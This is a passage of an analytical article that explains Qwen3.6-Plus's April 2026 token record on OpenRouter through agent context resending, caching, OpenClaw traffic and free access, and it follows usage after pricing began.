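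OpenRouter's model pages divide a day's tokens into prompt, reasoning and completion tokens. On 2 April, OpenRouter's *Qwen3.6 Plus (free)* (2026) listed 37.6 billion prompt tokens, 359 million reasoning tokens and 240 million completion tokens for the finished model. OpenRouter's own 6 April version of the page does not seem to survive, but a copy on another website shows nearly the same proportions at twenty times the volume. The preview's figures for 30 March come from OpenRouter's *Qwen3.6 Plus Preview (free)* (2026), and the later ones come from copies of that page made on 1 and 2 April.

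| Listing and date | Prompt, billion | Reasoning, billion | Completion, billion | Prompt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, 30 March | 8.88 | 0.084 | 0.070 | 98.3% |
| Preview, 1 April | 605 | 2.67 | 2.84 | 99.1% |
| Preview, 2 April | 188 | 1.56 | 1.03 | 98.6% |
| Finished model, 2 April | 37.6 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 98.4% |
| Finished model, 6 April | 801 | 9.04 | 5.09 | 98.3% |

In these shares, reasoning and completion are separate amounts. Aubakirova and colleagues included reasoning in completion, but the completion figures on the model pages cannot include it, because the reasoning figure is larger in four of the five readings.

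No breakdown into prompts, reasoning and replies is available for 3 April, which was probably the record day. If the proportions were the same as on 6 April, the 1.4 trillion tokens would include about 1.38 trillion tokens of prompts, 15 billion of reasoning and 9 billion of replies to users, or about 0.6 percent of the total for replies.

When people chat with a model, its replies are usually longer than their prompts, averaging 1.5 to 6.3 times as long in five public collections of chatbot conversations listed in *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (Ding, Zhu and Liu, 2025). The paper also analyzes 90 days of OpenRouter traffic from February to May 2025, in which the median model generated about 11 tokens per 100 prompt tokens. When the coding agent Cline ran tasks that required outside tools, the ratios of generated to prompt tokens were 2 to 30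 times lower than in the general traffic. Qwen3.6-Plus generated fewer than two tokens per 100 prompt tokens in every reading above, which is typical of an agent.

The ratio alone does not prove that agents sent the traffic. A program that summarizes a 50,000-token document in 800 tokens with a single request also has a prompt share of 98.4 percent.

### How an agent's prompts add up

Model APIs are largely stateless, meaning that the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. At each new step, an agent therefore resends its standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools, the user's request and everything that has happened since, and adds the latest action and its result, such as the output of a test.

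Suppose the first prompt is S tokens long and each step adds g tokens. The prompt at step k is then S + (k − 1)g tokens long, and the total input over n steps is

nS + gn(n − 1)/2.

The first term is the opening prompt, sent n times. The second is the accumulated history, and it grows with the square of the number of steps. Ding and colleagues give a more general version where each turn can add a different amount.

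In a hypothetical task of 50 steps, the opening prompt is 20,000 tokens, the history grows by 2,000 tokens a step, and the model outputs 1,200 tokens a step. These are round numbers, not measurements of Qwen3.6-Plus. The opening prompt contributes 50 × 20,000 = 1 million input tokens and the history contributes 2,000 × 1,225 = 2.45 million, for a total of 3.45 million. Output is 60,000 tokens, so input makes up 98.3 percent of all tokens, the same share as on 6 April.

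That match is weak evidence because other combinations of numbers would also produce it. The table below varies only the assumed number of steps.

| Steps | Last prompt | Total input | Total output | Input share | Tasks in 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1,200 | 94.3% | 66 million |
| 10 | 38,000 | 290,000 | 12,000 | 96.0% | 4.6 million |
| 31 | 80,000 | 1.55 million | 37,200 | 97.7% | 880,000 |
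| 50 | 118,000 | 3.45 million | 60,000 | 98.3% | 400,000 |
| 100 | 218,000 | 11.9 million | 120,000 | 99.0% | 116,000 |

The record would equal about 400,000 tasks of 50 steps each, or 1.4 billion chat exchanges of 1,000 tokens each. The 1,000-token length is also a round number, but it is reasonable because the average prompt and reply in WildChat, one of the collections that Ding and colleagues list, total about 740 tokens.

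The last prompt contains everything the agent has sent and is only 118,000 tokens long, so about 97 percent of the 3.45 million input tokens are repetition. This includes the model's own output. A token written at the first step counts once as output and then 49 more times as input. For this reason, *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), a comparison of coding agents across programming languages, reports output tokens as its main measure of usage. On that measure, the April record would be about 24 billion tokens.

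An agent has to shorten its history once the prompt no longer fits in the context window, so a larger window lets it resend the full history for more steps. With a window of 200,000 tokens, the agent in the example would reach the limit at step 91, after sending about 10 million tokens in total. With the million-token window of Qwen3.6-Plus, it could continue to step 491 and send 250 million. Few tasks are likely to run that long, and an agent can summarize its history sooner, though it has less need to with a larger window.

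The setting that keeps the model's reasoning from earlier turns also adds repeated input. If 750 of the 1,200 output tokens at each step are reasoning, resending them adds about 0.9 million tokens to the 50-step task. Alibaba's claim that the setting often saves tokens can be true only if the model then reasons less or finishes in fewer steps.

### Measurements of real agents

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured how many tokens coding agents use. They ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems from the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified. All the models used the same agent program, OpenHands, which resends the full history at each step. On average, a task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and about 3,500 times as many as a single-question reasoning problem.

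The illustrative task's 3.5 million tokens are plausible, since the problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest, averaged over models and attempts. The table above includes 31 rounds because the one run that the researchers trace step by step took that many. They describe the growth of input as exponential, but if each step adds a similar amount of text, it is quadratic, as in the formula.

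Their results also make it harder to treat the record as a measure of work done. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, and the gap remained on problems that every model solved. When the same model attempted the same problem four times, the attempt with the highest token use typically used twice as many tokens as the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Using more tokens did not reliably improve accuracy, which tended to peak at intermediate token use. In the attempts that used more tokens, agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

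A model that takes unnecessary steps can therefore rank above one that solves the same problems quickly. Bai and colleagues did not test Qwen3.6-Plus, but they tested an older Alibaba model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, which was among the heavier users of tokens. About half of its file operations were on files it had already opened or changed. It is unknown whether Qwen3.6-Plus also revisited files this often, but if it did, part of its record came from inefficiency.

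### Cached text still counts

Providers can avoid reprocessing all this repeated text by using prompt caching. They store the results of their computation on the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins in exactly the same way. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the match must start at the first token and that any change makes the stored results for everything after it unusable. An agent that puts the current time at the top of its instructions can therefore lose the benefit of caching on every call.

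Agents suit caching because they mostly add text to the end of the prompt. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of agents fixing bugs that required changes in several places, found that 96 percent of one agent's input was read from the cache. That is close to the 97 percent repetition in the 50-step example.

Caching reduces computation, and providers charge less for cached text, but the token count stays the same. OpenRouter's *The Cheapest Token Is a Cached One* gives an example of a request with 10,339 prompt tokens, 10,318 of them cached. Only 21 prompt tokens needed fresh processing, but with 60 tokens of output, the request still totals 10,399 tokens. The leaderboard adds up prompt and completion tokens, so it counts cached text in full.

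The share of April traffic that Alibaba served from a cache is unknown. Some providers cache automatically, but according to OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching*, Alibaba's explicit caching works only if the developer's program marks the text to store, and the stored text expires after five minutes. Agent programs often get such details wrong. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 caching defects that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents. The most common cause, with 37 cases, was code that enabled caching only for particular model names. Cline, for instance, at one point required the name to begin with "claude" or contain "anthropic", a check that a newly released Qwen model would fail.

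In 108 of the 120 cases, the defect raised costs and slowed replies without producing an error. Users of a free listing would not have seen the higher costs either. OpenClaw had 39 of the defects, the most of any agent in the study, although it also had by far the most code changes to search.

In August, the average price that OpenRouter customers paid for input on the model's paid listing implied that about half of the prompt tokens came from the cache. If the free listing had the same cache rate in April, Alibaba would have had to process roughly 0.7 trillion prompt tokens afresh on the record day. At a 96 percent rate, it would have had to process about 55 billion, and the leaderboard would still have shown 1.4 trillion tokens.

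### The shift towards long prompts in 2025

Prompts on OpenRouter had been getting longer well before Qwen3.6-Plus appeared. Aubakirova and colleagues analyzed records of billions of requests, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025, without access to their text. The average prompt grew from around 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000 over the period they charted, and the average output from about 150 to 400. By late 2025, prompts thus made up about 94 percent of the tokens in an average request.

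Programming was the main reason. Requests to write, explain or debug code routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens, while other prompts stayed short and changed little in length. Programming's share of all tokens rose from about 11 percent in early 2025 to more than half in the last weeks of the study. It is unclear what the 11 percent figure is based on, because the researchers say elsewhere that consistent subject labels began only in May 2025.

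The labels are also less reliable for agents because they depend on the opening of each prompt, which for an agent is usually standing instructions. A request for a coding agent to draft an email may therefore be labeled as programming. The growth in prompt length does not depend on the labels, since it is measured from token counts.

The data from Aubakirova and colleagues support the conclusion that agents and other programs with long prompts had come to dominate the token count. Aubakirova and colleagues also conclude, from the longer prompts, the growing use of tools and the move to reasoning models, that the median request is now part of an agent-like loop, but their data don't show this. They report average lengths and shares of tokens, and a minority of very long requests can raise both while the median request remains a short question.

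A newer figure, from late March 2026, is similar. According to the website Claw Times, AI Focus analyzed OpenRouter data and found that 93.4 percent of tokens in the programming category were input. For Qwen3.6-Plus, the share on 6 April was about 98.3 percent, so its users were probably running longer loops or sending larger files than most.

By 28 April the model also had a paid listing, and prompts made up 95.7 percent of that listing's tokens, according to a copy of OpenRouter's page. Paying users got about two and a half times as much output per prompt token as users of the free listing had on 6 April. Shorter agent tasks or a different mix of uses could explain the difference.

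### OpenClaw and the other programs

OpenRouter also ranks the programs that send it requests. A program appears in the ranking only if its developer opts in by adding to each request a header that identifies the program. A copy of OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* (2026) from 2 April shows agents in the first five places: OpenClaw with 853 billion tokens in a day, Kilo Code with 323 billion, Claude Code with 136 billion, Cline with 89 billion and Hermes Agent with 53 billion. These totals cover all the models each program used.

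OpenRouter includes OpenClaw among the coding agents, although it is not mainly a coding tool. It connects to a user's messaging apps and can run commands, browse the web, manage files and send emails. It also uses many tokens by design. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) explains that OpenClaw has to reload configuration files, stored memory and the full context for each conversation, so token use builds up quickly even in routine tasks.

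In August, *OpenClaw* (2026), a page on the tracker CodeSOTA, listed 139.8 billion tokens over 2.4 million requests from OpenClaw, or about 58,000 tokens per request. The page gives the period as 30 days, which looks too long for such a small total, but the average does not depend on it. If requests to Qwen3.6-Plus were the same size, the record came from about 24 million requests. If they averaged 20,000 tokens, a length that programming prompts routinely exceeded in 2025, it came from 70 million.

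Agent traffic was already growing fast before the Qwen preview was released. On 23 March, OpenRouter's ranking showed OpenClaw at 671 billion tokens a day, up 71 percent in a week. By 2 April its weekly growth had slowed to 37 percent, but from a higher base, and it was sending 5.83 trillion tokens a week, roughly a quarter of the platform's traffic. The five largest agents together had added about 2.8 trillion tokens in a week. The preview had processed at most 1.45 trillion by the end of 1 April, so the growth in agent traffic was large enough to supply all of it.

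The evidence connecting OpenClaw to the record is circumstantial. OpenClaw was the largest source of traffic on the platform, Alibaba published instructions for using it with the new model, and the model's tokens had the proportions typical of an agent. OpenRouter's model pages list the programs that used each model most over the past month. The list for early April would have settled whether agents were responsible, but it has since been overwritten.

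OpenClaw is also unlikely to have produced the record alone. Claw Times cited another analysis, which the firm Digital Applied published on 4 April, that put OpenClaw at 822 billion tokens a day. Even if all of those tokens had gone to Qwen3.6-Plus, they would have made up less than 60 percent of the record. The six largest agents in that analysis together sent about 1.47 trillion tokens a day across all models. If half of those had gone to Qwen3.6-Plus, they would have made up only about half of the record.

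The figures may not be from the record day, and the agents' traffic could have jumped when the finished model appeared. Otherwise, much of the 1.4 trillion tokens must have come from programs lower in the ranking or missing from it. Many of those could also be agents, since developers of private agents have little reason to add the header that identifies their program.

OpenClaw has since become a much smaller part of OpenRouter's traffic. Its total, which appears to cover about a month, was 18.6 trillion tokens in early April, 6.95 trillion in a May copy of OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* (2026), and 10.5 trillion in the current version of that page, from December. The December total is little more than 1 percent of the platform's volume. OpenClaw's most-used model is now Step 5 Preview, from the Chinese company StepFun, and none of its top ten is a Qwen model.

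## Free access and what happened when it ended

An agent that resends its whole history at every step is expensive to run on a paid model. Running one on Qwen3.6-Plus cost nothing in the first days of April 2026 because OpenRouter listed the finished model at $0 for both input and output. The preview had also been free. The free listing lost its traffic about a week after the release. By early June, the paid listing was processing 94 percent fewer tokens in a week than the free one had in its first six days. Free access accounts for most of that difference, though use had already dropped substantially while the model was still free, and some other models kept more of their traffic once they cost money.

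### The terms

In exchange for free access, developers let their prompts and the model's replies be collected. OpenRouter's *Qwen3.6 Plus Preview* (2026) carries a notice that this data "can be used to improve the model". Alibaba, which ran the preview, presumably collected it. For developers using agents, the data included their projects' source files and, for OpenClaw users, possibly their emails.

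The notice may not have applied on the record day. The finished model had its own page, and a copy from 2 April has no such notice. The notice covered the preview's 1.64 trillion tokens, but it is unclear whether Alibaba could also use the 1.4 trillion tokens from 3 April.

OpenRouter also limited how often people could call free models. A copy of its pricing page from 2 April lists a limit of 50 requests a day for users who had bought no credits and 1,000 a day for those with at least $10 in credits. OpenRouter capped both groups at 20 requests a minute. According to an OpenRouter help page, a customer who has once bought $10 of credits keeps the higher limit after spending them. The minimum fee was 80 cents, so a single payment of $10.80 was enough for 1,000 free requests a day. Failed requests counted towards the limit, and the company running a popular free model could slow users down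 further at busy times.

According to OpenRouter's documentation, the limits applied to all of an account's free models together, so a developer could not get another 1,000 requests by switching to another free model. They covered every model whose name ended in ":free", including the finished Qwen model. But OpenRouter also mentions, in documentation from November, that some accounts and endpoints are exempt, without naming them. It may have exempted Qwen's listing or a few large customers in April.

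Users could have set the record without an exemption from the request limits. If their requests were as long as OpenClaw's, the record took about 24 million of them. At the higher limit, 24,000 accounts could have sent that many by using their full allowance. At the lower limit, it would have taken 480,000 accounts. OpenRouter claimed more than 8 million developers in May, so either number is possible.

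Without exemptions, though, a few large customers could not have produced the record. An account that filled the million-token context window in each of its 1,000 daily requests would have used a billion tokens. Reaching the record would have taken 1,400 such accounts, and real accounts send much shorter prompts.

### Why free tokens multiply

Free access is most attractive to the people who use the most tokens, because they save the most money. The hypothetical 50-step agent task described earlier, with 3.45 million input tokens and 60,000 output tokens, would cost about $1.24 without caching at the price Alibaba later charged ($0.325 per million input tokens and $1.95 per million output tokens). A developer who uses all 1,000 daily free requests on such tasks can run 20 of them and save about $25 a day. A typical chat exchange of several hundred tokens would cost around a tenth of a cent,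 so a person who only chats saves almost nothing.

Free access also changes how each developer uses a model. A developer who pays by the token has reasons to shorten an agent's history, fix faulty caching, send easy steps to a cheaper model and stop an agent that is stuck in a loop. On a free model, none of this saves money. The developer can also leave an agent running overnight, or give it the same task three times and keep the best result, which increases token use even without new users.

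OpenRouter's limits did little to restrain this, because they counted requests, not tokens. A prompt of 100,000 tokens used up as much of the allowance as a prompt of 100. Users close to the limit therefore had a reason to put as much text as possible into each request, whereas a per-token price encourages shorter prompts. Prompts later made up a smaller share of tokens on the paid listing than they had on the free one, which fits this account but supports it only weakly, since the two listings may have had different kinds of users.

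Alibaba earned nothing from these tokens and had to pay for the computing. In return, it got a test of its servers under heavy agent traffic and first place in a ranking that the Chinese press reported within two days of the release. It could also collect records of agents working on real tasks, at least from the preview. Such records are valuable for training because they often contain test results as well as the model's actions, showing which actions worked.

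Digital Applied's *OpenRouter Rankings April 2026* (2026) describes a further motive for offering free access, which is to make developers dependent on a model and then charge them for production work. If Alibaba hoped for that, the results on OpenRouter were modest. At the posted prices, the paid listing's volume in early June was worth about $150,000 a week, before any savings from caching.

### The fall in April

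OpenRouter does not give an end date for the free listing, and a later version of its page still shows the price as free. The date has to be inferred from the token counts.

The free listing still ranked first on the 8 April leaderboard, which covers use through 7 April. The website AI Viewer also last synced its copy of OpenRouter's entry for the listing on 8 April, which weakly suggests that the entry disappeared soon afterwards.

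Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) gives better evidence of when free access ended. It uses data captured from OpenRouter's charts on 14 April, when all Qwen models together had processed 9.71 trillion tokens in the last four weeks. The two listings of Qwen3.6-Plus processed 6.24 trillion of those up to 5 April, and the finished model's listing processed another 1.67 trillion on 6 and 7 April. That leaves at most 1.8 trillion for 8 to 12 April, and other Qwen models must have processed some of it. At the pace of 6 and 7 April, the free listing would have processed 1.8 trillion tokens in about two days, so it had closed or lost most of its traffic by about 9 April.

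(At least 7.9 of the 9.71 trillion tokens were free. Codesota nevertheless prices Qwen's tokens at an average of $0.77 per million when it estimates each company's share of spending, so its figure for Qwen is much too high.)

Press figures also suggest that the free listing did not keep up its pace of 6 and 7 April for the whole week. Coinlive reported that the Chinese models among OpenRouter's top nine processed 4.441 trillion tokens in the week of 13 to 19 April, 23.77 percent less than in the week before, so their total for 6 to 12 April was about 5.83 trillion. At its earlier pace, the free listing alone would have processed about 5.85 trillion that week, leaving nothing for DeepSeek, MiniMax and the others.

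In the week of 13 to 19 April, no Qwen model was in the top nine, so Qwen3.6-Plus had fewer than 0.961 trillion tokens, the seventh model's total.

| Period, 2026 | Tokens, trillion | Average per day, trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 April | about 4.4 | about 1.5 |
| 6 and 7 April | 1.67 | 0.84 |
| 8 to 12 April | at most 1.8 | at most 0.36 |
| 13 to 19 April | under 0.96 | under 0.14 |
| A week in early June | 0.383 | 0.055 |

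The paid listing had opened by 28 April. A copy of its OpenRouter page from that day shows only about 2 billion tokens, possibly because the day's count had just begun. By 12 May, the model ranked 31st for the week on OpenRouter. In early June, OpenRouter listed it with 383 billion weekly tokens and marked both prices as 35 percent off, which implies regular prices of $0.50 and $3.00. OpenRouter's downloadable data would give the exact closing date and a figure for the week of 20 to 26 April.

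Weekly traffic fell 92 percent, from 4.6 trillion tokens in the release week to 383 billion in early June. Tokens per day fell further, by 96 percent from the record weekend, because the finished model had processed its 4.6 trillion in less than four days. As OpenRouter grew over the same two months, the model's share of traffic fell from 17 percent in its release week to 1.5 percent or less.

### How much of the fall came from the price

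Usage fell by more than 40 percent after the record weekend, while the model was still free, so the price could not have caused that drop. In absolute terms, the drop was almost half of the decline between the record weekend and June.

Agents were sending less traffic in general. The five largest agents on the OpenRouter leaderboard of 3 April used a combined 1.45 trillion tokens a day across all models, and the top five on the 8 April leaderboard used 1.23 trillion, or 15 percent less. This can explain only part of Qwen's early drop. Many developers may also have finished trying out the new model, or Alibaba may have begun to turn away requests at busy times. In either case, Qwen3.6-Plus would have settled well below 1.4 trillion tokens a day even if it had stayed free.

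By early June, use had fallen another 93 percent from 0.84 trillion tokens a day. By then developers had newer models to choose from. Digital Applied's *OpenRouter June 2026* (2026) counts five major models that OpenRouter listed between 27 May and 4 June, including Qwen3.7-Plus, the obvious replacement. Some developers who would have paid for Qwen3.6-Plus in April had surely moved on.

These five newer models cannot explain the mid-April figures, because they were still more than a month away. In the week of 13 to 19 April, Qwen3.6-Plus processed less than 0.14 trillion tokens a day, at least 84 percent below its level on 6 and 7 April. Tencent's Hy3 preview, another free rival, did not launch until 22 April.

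But the drop in the mid-April figures may not show how many people found the model too expensive, because Alibaba may not have opened the paid listing straight after the free one closed. If it opened only towards the end of the month, developers could not have used the model on OpenRouter in mid-April even if they had wanted to pay. The rank of 31st in May does not have this problem, because the paid listing was certainly open by then. That rank also predates Qwen3.7-Plus.

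Some of the lost traffic may have gone directly to Alibaba, where OpenRouter could not count it. Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, still offered 1,000 free calls a day when the free listing lost its traffic. According to AI Suka's *Qwen Code Free Tier Discontinued*, Alibaba cut this to 100 on 13 April and ended it on 15 April. An AI agent wrote that article, but it cites the code changes. Developers could then subscribe to Alibaba's Coding Plan for $50 a month. At OpenRouter's price, 40 of the hypothetical 50-step tasks would cost the same, so anyone running several a day had good reason to consider the subscription.

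When free access ended, Qwen3.6-Plus went from costing nothing to costing more than twice as much as DeepSeek V3.2, a popular rival. The 50-step task would cost $1.24 on Qwen3.6-Plus and about 50 cents on DeepSeek V3.2, which was priced at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash was still free. Alibaba might have kept more of the traffic with a lower price.

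With these reservations, free access probably accounted for more than four fifths of the tokens that Qwen3.6-Plus was still processing on 6 and 7 April. If the extra traffic on the record day came from people who were only trying the model out, the share that day was at least as high, because they had even less reason to pay.

### New use or use taken from other models

When developers use a new model, they may be moving work from another model or doing work they would not otherwise have done. Fradkin, an economist at Boston University, looked for both effects on OpenRouter in *Demand for LLMs* (2025). Fradkin collected daily token counts for 249 models between 11 January and 11 April 2025, and compared the traffic of likely competitors before and after three model releases.

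Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, took traffic from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama did not obviously change. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash the same month, none of the comparable cheap or fast models lost traffic, and Fradkin concluded that the release might have greatly expanded the market. Use of Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew quickly, with no obvious loss for other models. OpenRouter offered a free version of it with tight limits, so Fradkin wanted to see data from the full release before judging its lasting effect.

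In all three cases, use jumped after the release and stabilized within a few weeks. Qwen3.6-Plus made the jump but then lost nearly everything.

Fradkin states that the method depends on two assumptions: no other event around the time of the release affects demand as strongly, and the release itself neither brings people to OpenRouter nor drives them away. A free model from a well-known company probably violates the second assumption, because it gives people a reason to open an account.

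After Qwen's free listing closed, OpenRouter's weekly total fell from 27 trillion tokens in the week to 5 April to 20.6 trillion in the week of 13 to 19 April, according to Coinlive. The total would have stayed about the same if developers had moved their work to other models on the platform. The drop of 6.4 trillion is close to the 6.24 trillion that the two Qwen listings processed in the release week.

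All other models together processed about 20.8 trillion tokens in the release week and between 19.6 and 20.6 trillion in mid-April, so they gained nothing overall from Qwen's departure. This, together with the platform's growth when Qwen arrived, is good evidence that most of the free tokens were additional use, which left OpenRouter when the offer ended. The totals are press calculations and other things changed in those two weeks, so the near-perfect match between the two drops is partly luck.

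Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro complicates this. It processed 4.79 trillion tokens in the seven days to 2 April and 1.76 trillion in the seven days to 7 April. Coinlive's figures imply about 0.6 trillion for 6 to 12 April, then a recovery to 1.15 trillion the next week. Some users may have tried Qwen and come back, but most of the traffic did not return, so Qwen's free offer is at best a partial explanation for Xiaomi's loss. MiMo's decline also shows that a model can lose three quarters of its use within weeks without any known change in price.

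Fradkin's study helps explain how a free model can gain so much use without displacing others. Developers seldom use just one model. In the coding agents Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model in the spring of 2025, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second and several others had substantial use. A developer who uses several models can give a free one the long, low-priority jobs and keep using the others for the rest.

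The investor Tunguz sees launches on OpenRouter as periods of attention and large-scale testing, followed by a surge in use. With Qwen3.6-Plus, the surge seems to have been mostly testing.

Fradkin lists how demand responds to price as the first open question about demand for language models, and writes that answering it would require price changes within a single model. The price of Qwen3.6-Plus did change, but that change can't be used to calculate the figure economists usually want, the percentage change in use for each percent change in price. Any increase from zero is infinitely large in percentage terms.

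### Other models that started free

Several other companies have launched models that were free on OpenRouter or in some of the programs that use them. The table compares the models' use before and after free access ended. "Free" in the second column refers only to the price on OpenRouter.

| Model | Free? | Free period | Tokens while free | Later tokens, when paid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
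| Grok Code Fast 1 | Only in some tools | Around September 2025 | 1.06 trillion, probably in a week | 0.40 trillion a week, early 2026 | −62% |
| Hunter Alpha, later MiMo V2 Pro | Unclear | 11 to 18 March 2026 | About 0.5 trillion a day | 4.79 trillion a week, to 2 April | +37% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Yes | 2 April to about 9 April | 6.27 trillion in six days | 0.38 trillion a week, early June | −94% |
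| Hy3 preview | Yes | 22 April to 8 May | 2.15 trillion a week | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hy3 | Yes | From 6 July | 11.5 trillion a week | 3.56 trillion a week, early September | −69% |
| Space Bunny Alpha | Yes | From 23 September | 13.9 trillion in five days | Unknown | Unknown |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | Yes | October | 12.6 trillion a week | Under 3.89 trillion a week | At least −69% |

Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from Elon Musk's xAI, is the least like Qwen3.6-Plus. TBPN Digest's *Grok Code Fast dominates OpenRouter but the data flatters xAI* (2025) put it at 1.06 trillion tokens, three times as many as Claude Sonnet 4, and described it as cheap. It was free in the code editor Cursor and some other tools. Free use in Cursor probably did not add to the count, since Fradkin found no public sign that Cursor sends its requests through OpenRouter. By early 2026, an OpenRouter ranking had the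 model at 57.2 billion tokens a day, or about 0.4 trillion a week. Many newer coding models had come out by then, so the end of free offers may not have caused the decline.

Hunter Alpha would be an exception if it was free. Xiaomi placed the model on OpenRouter anonymously on 11 March. Digital Applied reports that it was processing 500 billion tokens a day within a week, and that Xiaomi revealed on 18 March that it was MiMo V2 Pro. Use kept rising under the new name, reaching 3.28 trillion tokens on the weekly leaderboard of 27 March, 4.39 trillion on OpenRouter's leaderboard of 1 April and 4.79 trillion on that of 3 April. Codesota puts the model's average price at about $1.50 per million tokens, several times what Alibaba later charged for Qwen3.6-Plus.

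Hunter Alpha may have been free, as were other anonymous models on OpenRouter such as Owl Alpha and Space Bunny Alpha. A Digital Applied article dated 1 April gives Hunter Alpha's price as $0.30 per million tokens, which would mean that it was never free. That price is doubtful because the article also ranks Claude Sonnet 4.6 second with 2.18 trillion weekly tokens, while OpenRouter's own leaderboard of that day has it fifth with 1.04 trillion.

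Xiaomi managed the transition better than Alibaba. The anonymous and official versions of its model were both in the ranking for 16 to 22 March, according to Wallstreetcn's *For three consecutive weeks, the usage of domestic models has surpassed that* (2026), so developers had time to switch. Codesota uses catalogue prices, which do not show who paid. Makers of agents may have covered the cost for their users, as Cursor did with Grok.

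Tencent's Hy3 preview was free from 22 April to 8 May, and its OpenRouter page displayed the end date in advance. Six days before the deadline, it led the ranking with 2.15 trillion weekly tokens, up 1,356 percent. *Model Roundup*, a developer's weekly column, compared this to a liquidation sale: "Everyone's grabbing tokens before they cost money." A known deadline gives developers a reason to do work earlier than they otherwise would. Use after the deadline is then temporarily below its long-run level at the same price.

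The finished Hy3, free from 6 July, reached 11.5 trillion tokens in its second week. On an OpenRouter leaderboard with data to 9 September, it was no longer labelled free and had 3.56 trillion tokens, which appears to be a weekly total. Its share of the platform's traffic had fallen from 18 percent to less than 4 percent. Tencent had since replaced it with Hy4 preview, which led the same leaderboard with 19.7 trillion tokens, so many of Hy3's users had probably switched.

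Space Bunny Alpha had the largest free debut. An anonymous company put it on OpenRouter on 23 September, and by 27 September it had processed 13.9 trillion tokens, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜* (2026). Outside testers ran 50 short texts through it and got the same token counts as with MiniMax's models. Since companies use different tokenizers, the match suggested that MiniMax had made the model, and some developers guessed that it was an early version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash. No company had claimed it by 29 September.

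By late October, Space Bunny Alpha was not in OpenRouter's weekly top ten, although it was still third over the past 30 days with 46.9 trillion tokens. The free listing of MiniMax M3.1 Flash had 12.6 trillion tokens for the week. If the developers' guess was right, these were the same model, which MiniMax gave away under both names.

MiniMax's paid listing took over part of the traffic at the end of that week. The gain did not continue and may not have lasted. On a later OpenRouter leaderboard, M3.1 Flash is outside the top ten. Tenth place had 3.89 trillion tokens a week, so M3.1 Flash's weekly total was at least 69 percent below the free listing's highest known weekly total.

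Qwen3.6-Plus had the steepest known fall among these models. Some of the gap is due to timing, because its figure dates from about two months after the free period and the later models were measured against a fast-growing platform. Usage also fell for every other model that was certainly free and has a later figure.

### Paid successes and free failures

Paid models have also reached volumes like Qwen's. MiMo V2 Pro processed 4.79 trillion tokens in the seven days to 2 April, more than the 4.6 trillion the free Qwen listing processed in its release week, although Qwen reached its total in fewer days. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna processed 12.9 trillion tokens, apparently in one week. OpenAI sold that model at a promotional price, and DoNews attributes its wide use to the low cost.

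By the autumn, paid models dominated the top of the ranking. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 had 58 trillion tokens a week on the same leaderboard that MiniMax M3.1 Flash had dropped out of. Even Claude Opus 5.5 had 8.23 trillion in a week of late October, although Codesota estimated in April that Anthropic's models averaged about $8 per million tokens. These totals show that developers will pay for trillions of tokens when a model suits them. But OpenRouter was much larger by then than in early April, so the totals do not show that Qwen3.6-Plus could have set its record as a paid model.

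The "(free)" label also does not reliably identify the free models in the ranking. Space Bunny Alpha cost nothing but did not have the label. Counting only the labelled models therefore misses some of the largest free offers.

Many free models have attracted little use. NVIDIA's models processed 231 billion tokens in the four weeks before Codesota's April snapshot, and *Model Roundup* listed one of them, Nemotron 3 Super, among the free options two weeks later. In late October, two newly listed free models, Flint and Mammoth 1, processed 171 billion and 704 million tokens in their first full or partial week. MiniMax's free model processed nearly 18,000 times as many as Mammoth 1 that week.

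Step 3.5 Flash is the closest comparison for April, because it was free on OpenRouter in the same weeks as Qwen3.6-Plus. Its weekly total fell gradually from 1.53 trillion tokens on OpenRouter's 27 March leaderboard to 1.25 trillion on the 8 April one. *Model Roundup* praised it for growing slowly over three months without publicity. Qwen3.6-Plus processed more tokens on its record day than Step 3.5 Flash did in the whole week covered by the 8 April leaderboard.

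## Model quality, publicity and Anthropic's change of terms

Step 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus were both free on OpenRouter in the first week of April, but only Qwen3.6-Plus set a record, so price alone cannot explain it. Developers may have thought Qwen3.6-Plus was the better model, and Alibaba publicized it a good deal. In the same week, Anthropic made it much more expensive to run OpenClaw on Claude, which gave OpenClaw's users a reason to look for another model.

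### Coding scores

Alibaba reported that Qwen3.6-Plus solved 78.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description and the code from before programmers fixed it. Its fix counts only if it passes all of the tests, which the model cannot see.

The score comes from a chart that an Alibaba researcher posted on X on 31 March. ToolHalla's *Qwen 3.6 Plus Review* (2026) reproduces the figures, in percent or points. The models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 come from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot AI, respectively.

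| Test | Qwen3.6-Plus | Claude Opus 4.5 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 78.8 | 80.9 | 77.8 | 76.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software problems) | 56.6 | 57.1 | 55.1 | 53.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work on a command line) | 61.6 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 50.8 |
| Claw-Eval (tasks for agents) | 58.7 | 59.6 | 57.7 | 52.9 |

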